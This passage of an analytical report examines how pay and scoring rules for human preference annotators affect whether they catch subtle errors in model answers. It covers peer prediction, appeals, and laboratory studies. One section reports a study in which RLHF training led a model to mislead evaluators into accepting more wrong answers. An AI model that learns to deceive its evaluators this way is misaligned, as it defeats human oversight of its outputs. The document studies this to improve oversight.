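Raising *n* from 100 to 400 therefore cuts the shortfall to about 44% of its former size with a single bonus, and to 25% with proportional pay. These rates apply to large samples, so a single bonus could still be better for some small values of *n*.

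Proportional pay does better than a bonus with a pass mark because a pass mark encourages annotators to score just high enough to be fairly sure of the bonus. As the vendor measures more comparisons, luck matters less, so annotators can aim closer to the mark and save effort. Some who aim above the mark will still miss it through bad luck and lose the whole bonus, so people who dislike that risk need higher pay to accept the job. Under proportional pay, one unlucky mismatch lowers pay only slightly.

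The result depends on annotators being able to choose any level of care. Earlier work that Liu and colleagues cite found the single bonus best when annotators can choose only between a few levels, such as checking everything or nothing. Real annotators can check the first two facts in an answer and skip the rest, so the newer model seems more realistic.

A better payment rule can't fix a poor measure of quality. If pay rises with self-consistency, the annotator who always picks the longer answer earns the most. When the vendor measures quality with planted errors and those errors are subtle, it works better to pay in proportion to the number found, such as $30 for each one, than to pay one large bonus for finding eight out of ten.

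### Bonus-penalty payments

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a peer prediction rule specifically for comparisons. It needs three answers to the same prompt and three annotators, each of whom compares one pair. Suppose answer A is the plain sentence with Germany, B is the neat table with Italy, and C is another plain answer with the right facts. Maya compares A with B, Leo compares C with B, and Nina compares C with A. Let *x*, *y* and *z* stand for their choices. Each is 1 if the person prefers the answer named first in their pair and −1 if they prefer the other. Maya's payment is

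pay = *xy* − *xz*

She gains if her choice has the same sign as Leo's and loses if it has the same sign as Nina's. The table shows her pay in dollars.

| Leo prefers | Nina prefers | Maya chooses A | Maya chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over B | A over C | $2 | −$2 |
| C over B | C over A | $0 | $0 |
| B over C | A over C | $0 | $0 |
| B over C | C over A | −$2 | $2 |

If Maya prefers A to B, that suggests A is strong and B is weak. She should therefore expect C to beat B more often than it beats A, so she can expect to earn more by choosing A. A vendor could add $2 to every payment so that nobody owed money.

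Chen and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more. If everyone always chooses the answer named first, *x*, *y* and *z* are all 1 and everyone earns nothing. The proof assumes that if people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C even more strongly, and that it doesn't matter which annotator judges which pair.

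That second assumption causes problems when errors are subtle. Suppose Maya has looked up the final, but only 30% of the other annotators catch the error in B, and nine in ten of those who miss it prefer the table. C then beats B only 37% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), while C and A are equally good, so each beats the other half the time. Maya loses 26 cents on average by choosing A and gains 26 cents by choosing B. She earns more by reporting the error only if more than 44% of the others catch it. With these numbers, the threshold is the same under simple output agreement.

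The proof doesn't cover this case. In the model, Maya's opinion is a sample from the same pool as everyone else's, so it is her best evidence of what the others will think. An annotator who knows that an error is easy to miss has extra information about the others, so she expects a lower reward for answering honestly.

The rule also rewards shortcuts based on length, as the impossibility result predicts. The average payment is 67 cents if everyone picks the longer answer and the lengths are in random order, but 43 cents if everyone judges carefully and each person independently makes a mistake in one comparison out of ten.

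Chen and colleagues tested the rule on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. They calculated what each person would have earned, averaged over 100 random draws of sushi and partners. More than 75% would have earned a positive amount by reporting their real preferences, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. To limit disagreement, the researchers had chosen a fairly uniform group of women aged 30 to 49 who mostly grew up in the same part of Japan. The rule also held up in further tests with less similar people. However, the payments were hypothetical, and random answers are much easier to deter than a shortcut that everyone shares.

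The model leaves out the effort of judging and assumes that annotators care only about their pay. Some may also want to influence the AI model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes training methods meant to ensure that annotators gain no such influence by misreporting their preferences, though these methods somewhat reduce the quality of the final model.

### Written reasons, appeals and rewards for dissent

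Under all the rules so far, annotators submit a choice and wait for a score. They can also write a reason that points the reviewer to the match record, which kept the careful annotator above the cutoff in the earlier example. An appeal lets annotators contest a bad score.

Some companies that pay annotators accept appeals. HumanSignal, the maker of Label Studio, also hires contractors for annotation projects, many of which involve private data from AI companies, according to its *Conduct & confidentiality* page. Consistent quality determines who stays on a project and who gets invited to new ones. Under *Removal, disputes & appeals*, a contractor can challenge a quality decision, a rejected task or an action against their account. According to *How Disputes and Appeals Work*, they have to send the support team a detailed description and any supporting information, and the team reviews the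 case and replies.

Two other systems handle disputes over single tasks, though neither is for preference labeling. The help page *Disputes* describes one used in data-coding work. A quality analyst who finds an error edits the worker's answer and sends it back. The worker can disagree and explain why. The same analyst then decides whether to restore the original answer, and the worker's pay depends on the final version. The worker's explanation reaches someone who can reverse the edit, but the analyst has to admit a mistake to do so.

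CrowdSurf, a crowd-work company, changes a worker's score when it approves a dispute, but limits how many disputes each worker can file. New workers start with none and earn one for every 100 tasks reviewed. In the earlier example where the reviewer missed 70% of subtle errors, a careful annotator would have about seven correct labels of this kind marked wrong in every 100 reviewed, but could dispute only one of them.

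Even unlimited appeals would only restore lost pay. Suppose an annotator spends six extra minutes finding an error, a reviewer rejects the label, and the annotator spends five more minutes on a successful appeal. The annotator earns $6, the same as someone who skimmed the comparison and matched the reviewer the first time. To make the search worthwhile, the vendor would have to pay extra when an annotator who disagreed with the reviewer turns out to be right. None of the vendors discussed here describes such a reward, although some may offer one privately.

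If one comparison in ten contains an error, a reward of $30 for each upheld dissent would cover the time spent checking all ten. Ten comparisons at $6 cost the vendor $60, so the reward would raise its labeling bill by half, and by more if several annotators found the same error. The vendor would also have to pay reviewers to judge the claims, including bad ones. If an appeal took five minutes and could earn $36, an annotator who earns $30 an hour would profit from any appeal with more than a 7% chance of success. A limit like CrowdSurf's would discourage weak appeals, but it would have to be much more generous than one per 100 tasks. The vendor could instead give annotators back each appeal they win, so that only people who were usually wrong would run out of appeals.

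## How pay in laboratory studies differs from commercial pay

The sixth premise of the argument is that laboratory studies of annotators seldom reproduce commercial conditions. This premise is easier to test than the ones about vendors because researchers usually report what they paid. It is only partly true. Some studies pay by the task, and at least one dropped people for disagreeing with the consensus, but none of the studies below did both.

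### Studies that pay for each judgment

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human approval, makes the model's mistakes harder to catch. They hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each person saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 if correct and $1.50 if not. Another ten people, all students with programming experience, had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and earned between $1 and $9 for each decision.

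The training hardly improved the model's answers about the passages or its programs, but evaluators accepted more of the wrong ones. The share they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for answers, which is worse than guessing at random, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs.

This pay is a piece rate plus an accuracy bonus. Someone who guessed within seconds would have averaged $2.25 a judgment, yet the people reading passages used their full three minutes. One reason may be that the researchers had already dismissed careless workers. They hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, gave each a training round, and let go of those who did badly, cheated or agreed with the model blindly.

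The programmers didn't act only to maximize their pay either. A judgment made with full confidence paid $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, while one made with 75% confidence paid $4 or $2. Even a pure guess therefore earned $5 on average with full confidence and only $3 with 75%. A programmer who cared only about pay would always have claimed full confidence, but after the training many approved faulty programs with 75% confidence.

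Pay in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) was closer to a commercial piece rate. Workers on Prolific earned 60 pence for checking a pair of model answers for errors, or 30 pence for rating a pair's overall quality, and could do up to 200 tasks. They received no bonus for accuracy. Workers who failed an attention check risked a rejection, which could have shut them out of similar studies, since this one accepted only people with a 100% approval record.

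These workers marked factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers. The researchers checked a sample themselves and found errors in 20.3%. When the researchers told the models to sound authoritative, the workers' figure fell to 2.2% and the researchers' rose to 24.6%. The researchers acknowledge that their own marks aren't an unbiased standard, but the gap is large.

At this rate of pay, workers had little time for checking. The median worker earned over £13 an hour, so a typical pair of answers took less than 2 minutes and 46 seconds. In that time the worker had to read both answers and check each for seven kinds of error, which leaves less than 12 seconds per judgment. Workers were also asked to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

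Part of the gap may come from Hosking and colleagues' use of the most common verdict among several people, which has the same drawback as the majority votes described earlier. If four people each catch 30% of errors independently and raise no false alarms, their combined marks will show only about 22% of the errors. The workers' 4.3% is 21% of the researchers' 20.3%, so individual workers may have caught closer to a third of the errors than a fifth.

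In over 97% of the attention tests, the annotators rated an answer written for a different prompt below a normal one. They were not clicking at random, but an annotator can easily pass this kind of test without checking any facts.

### Studies that pay by the hour

Two studies of debate paid their judges hourly. In a debate, two experts argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks an answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

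The 19 participants were New York University employees, including 12 undergraduates from its debate team and six of the researchers. Their pay didn't depend on their scores, which only determined their place on a leaderboard. A judge's score was

log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds requested)

A judge who was 90% sure scored −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong, before the charge for extra rounds. Under this formula, judges get the highest average score by reporting exactly what they believe, whatever anyone else thinks.

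Judges paid by the hour still sometimes stopped too early. In a third of the wrong decisions, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after a change of mind. Michael and colleagues had expected judges to continue because the charge for another round was small. They suspect that the effort of judging another round also discouraged judges, which they hadn't allowed for.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with AI models. Their human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing one model argue for a single answer, and 60% with no help. The judges came from Pareto, the labeling company that argues for pay per task, but they earned $35 an hour, including during training.

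Khan and colleagues did use agreement to decide which workers to keep. After a week of training and a week of testing, they cut the group from 30 to 21 by removing everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the consensus and everyone whose written explanations were poor. They knew the correct answers but deliberately didn't use them to choose whom to remove. They later found that accuracy and agreement ranked the workers very similarly.

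That result counts against the fear that agreement scoring removes the best annotators, at least when the consensus is usually right. If the consensus is right on 90% of questions, someone who is right 80% of the time, on every kind of question, will match it 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), while someone who is right 60% of the time will match it only 58% of the time, so the better judge scores higher. But when errors are subtle, the consensus is wrong and some people are much better than others at noticing them. The debate judges weren't allowed to see the story, so none of them could be the one person who had looked up the answer.

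### Newer studies

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people on Prolific to judge GPT-4's answers to questions that the model got right 75% of the time. They tested financial incentives tied to the quality of responses, and whether reading arguments for both answers first helped. The arguments gave no overall advantage, but they improved accuracy when the model was wrong.

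In a second experiment, participants could research the model's answers online. They became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. Paying annotators for more time to check may therefore achieve little if they spend it looking for support for answers they already believe.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked 507 people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a one-sided argument didn't help. Combining several judges' answers in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could learn over time which answers were safe to give.

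Some studies pay a fixed sum. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) gave three undergraduates a $75 gift card each for about six hours of judging whether model answers were correct. Together they produced 10,800 labels, or about one every six seconds per person. They had the correct answers to compare against, and they agreed closely with one another. At that speed they could hardly have checked a long response for errors that an answer key wouldn't reveal.

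In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), workers on the annotation platform Karya evaluated answers from health chatbots and penalized even subtle factual errors that AI judges tended to miss. This is a counterexample to the idea that people doing small tasks overlook details. Training made the workers much more willing to criticize an answer by helping them understand that they were not being evaluated themselves, whereas commercial annotators know that they are.

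The table compares the studies by how they paid and selected people.

| Study | Who judged | Pay, and what earned a bonus | Did the researchers know the truth? | Could poor scores cost future work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 35 Upwork freelancers and 10 students | Per judgment, with more for correct ones | Yes | Yes, in the training round |
| Hosking and colleagues | Prolific workers | Per pair of answers, no accuracy bonus | They checked a sample themselves | Yes, for failed attention checks |
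| Michael and colleagues | 19 university employees | Hourly, with a leaderboard but no bonus | Yes | None described |
| Khan and colleagues | 30 Pareto workers, later 21 | $35 an hour, no bonus described | Yes, but they didn't select on it | Yes, in the test week, for low agreement or poor explanations |
| Recchia and colleagues | 192 Prolific workers | Tested incentives for response quality | Yes | Joining required a 97% approval record |
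| *Flaw or Artifact?* | Three undergraduates | $75 for about six hours, no bonus described | Yes, and so did the annotators | None described |

Both commercial practices appear in the table, but in separate studies. Hosking and colleagues paid a piece rate without requiring workers to agree with anyone, and Khan and colleagues removed people for low agreement but didn't pay them by the piece.

### What an accuracy bonus changes

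An accuracy bonus pays an annotator for being right even when the others are wrong. At Wen and colleagues' rates, an annotator who has looked up the 2008 final earns $3 for choosing Response 2 and $1.50 for choosing the table, regardless of how many others choose the table. Under output agreement, the same annotator could expect to lose money by reporting the error.

A laboratory study that pays a bonus for accuracy shows only how many errors annotators notice when reporting them honestly earns more money. It can't show whether annotators keep quiet about errors they have found, because it gives them no reason to.

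How strongly the bonus rewards checking also depends on how common errors are. Wen and colleagues chose most of their questions so that right and wrong outputs were equally frequent. An evaluator who accepts every output is then right half the time, and one who catches every error earns 75 cents more per judgment on average. If only one output in ten were wrong, catching every error would earn an average of 15 cents more. For someone who values their time at $30 an hour, 75 cents pays for 90 seconds of checking and 15 cents pays for 18 seconds.

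A bonus for overall accuracy can reward people for not checking. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, a participant who accepted every answer would have been right 75% of the time without catching any errors. The researchers also reanalyzed an earlier study in which people with an AI assistant outperformed both the assistant and people working alone. Its participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and trusted the assistant on the rest. Liu and colleagues' Prolific experiment has a related weakness, since its bonus depended on gold questions with obvious answers.

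### What flat pay changes

An uncapped hourly wage removes the reward for working fast. Unless someone checks the work, it also removes the penalty for carelessness. The net effect depends on which of the two had influenced workers more.

The planet search and the proofreading experiment suggest that both matter, so a researcher who replaces a commercial piece rate with flat pay could raise or lower error detection.

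A fixed sum for a fixed batch of work, such as the undergraduates' $75 gift cards, still gives people a reason to finish early, so flat pay doesn't mean a study is free of time pressure.

### Why commercial annotators might miss more

Studies often tell people what to look for. Hosking and colleagues asked one group whether each answer contained factual errors and another group only how good the answers were. Factual errors lowered the second group's ratings much less than a refusal to answer did. A preference comparison is closer to the second task, because annotators choose the better answer and decide for themselves how hard to look. People who can find an error when asked may not look for one otherwise.

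Laboratory participants also work for less time than commercial annotators. The 45 evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study worked about 150 hours in total, or a little over three hours each. Any carelessness or conformity that commercial annotators learn over months of feedback would hardly show up in that time.

Participant selection could bias results in the same direction. Wen and colleagues kept the evaluators who did well when checked against known answers. A vendor that selects people by agreement might lose those who find subtle errors, for the reasons given earlier.

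### Why commercial annotators might miss fewer

Some laboratory tasks are harder than commercial work. The passages in Wen and colleagues' study averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words. Reading one at 240 words a minute takes over 15 minutes, but the evaluators had three minutes. An annotator who has 12 minutes and a search engine to assess two short answers has a much better chance of judging correctly.

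In the two debate studies, the judges never saw the story, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult questions that most people had answered wrong when given only 45 seconds with the story. The wrong option was the one that earlier readers had named the best distractor. A developer's ordinary prompts will include many easier cases.

Commercial annotators may also have more to lose. A Prolific worker who misses an error in a 60-pence task loses little, while a commercial annotator could lose months of work. A missed error in a study usually counts as the final result, but in commercial work the vendor's reviewer or AI checker may still catch it.

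An error rate from one of these studies may therefore be too high or too low for a vendor's data. Comparisons within a study are more reliable because everyone worked under the same pay rule. If commercial annotators accepted only half as many wrong answers as Wen and colleagues' readers did, the share they accepted would still rise from 20.5% before the model's training to 32.6% after it. A different pay rule would undermine this finding only if it helped people much more with the mistakes of one version of the model than with those of the other.

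### An experiment that would settle it

A vendor could test the effects of both how it pays annotators and what it scores them against by extending the randomized experiment proposed earlier to four groups.

| | Scored by agreement with the majority | Scored against a trusted answer key |
|---|---|---|
| **Piece rate** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Hourly wage, no cap** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

As before, every group would get the same guidelines and comparisons, and one comparison in ten would contain a planted error. The vendor would set the piece rate so that someone working at the average pace earned the hourly wage, because otherwise a difference between groups might only reflect better pay. After every 50 comparisons, the vendor would remove the lowest-scoring tenth of each group, so that everyone faced the same overall risk of losing work and the groups differed only in how members could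 avoid it.

The main result would be the share of planted errors for which annotators choose the right answer. The vendor should also compare the people it removed with the people it kept. If those removed from Group 1 had caught more errors than those who stayed, agreement scoring would be removing careful annotators, as in the invented example earlier.

To tell whether annotators miss an error or hide it, the vendor could give a random half of each group a private notes field that doesn't affect their score. An annotator who writes "it was Germany" there and then chooses the table has noticed the error and hidden it. None of the studies above can detect this. Only half should have the field because it might itself prompt people to check.

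Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of errors caught, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 390 independent judgments of planted errors per group. Because one person's judgments aren't independent, the number needed grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of planted errors each person sees and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's judgments. The table assumes a correlation of 0.1 and a cost of $6 per comparison, before allowing for people who leave or lose their place.

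| | 50 comparisons each | 200 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors per person | 5 | 20 |
| Factor | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Judgments of planted errors per group | 546 | 1,131 |
| People per group | 110 | 57 |
| Total comparisons | 22,000 | 45,600 |
| Total cost | $132,000 | $273,600 |

The shorter version is cheaper but a poor test, because it lasts about ten hours at 12 minutes a comparison, and the vendor would remove people only at the end. The longer version lasts about 40 hours, which gives annotators time to see what reviewers catch and who is removed. The developer could still use the labels from the nine-tenths of comparisons that are ordinary, so the study's extra cost would be well below its total cost. Testing whether the two rules do more harm together would again take a larger sample, here about twice as many people.

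No published study appears to have tested piece-rate pay and agreement-based removal together on people judging model answers. The planet search study comes closest on pay, because it randomly assigned people to a piece rate or a time rate and used planted signals, but it didn't score anyone by agreement or involve model answers. Recchia and colleagues had people judge model answers and tested incentives, but didn't compare a piece rate with an hourly wage. Khan and colleagues removed people for low agreement, but had no comparison group selected in another way. Vendors could run the combined experiment more easily than a university could, because they already have the annotators, payment systems and removal rules.
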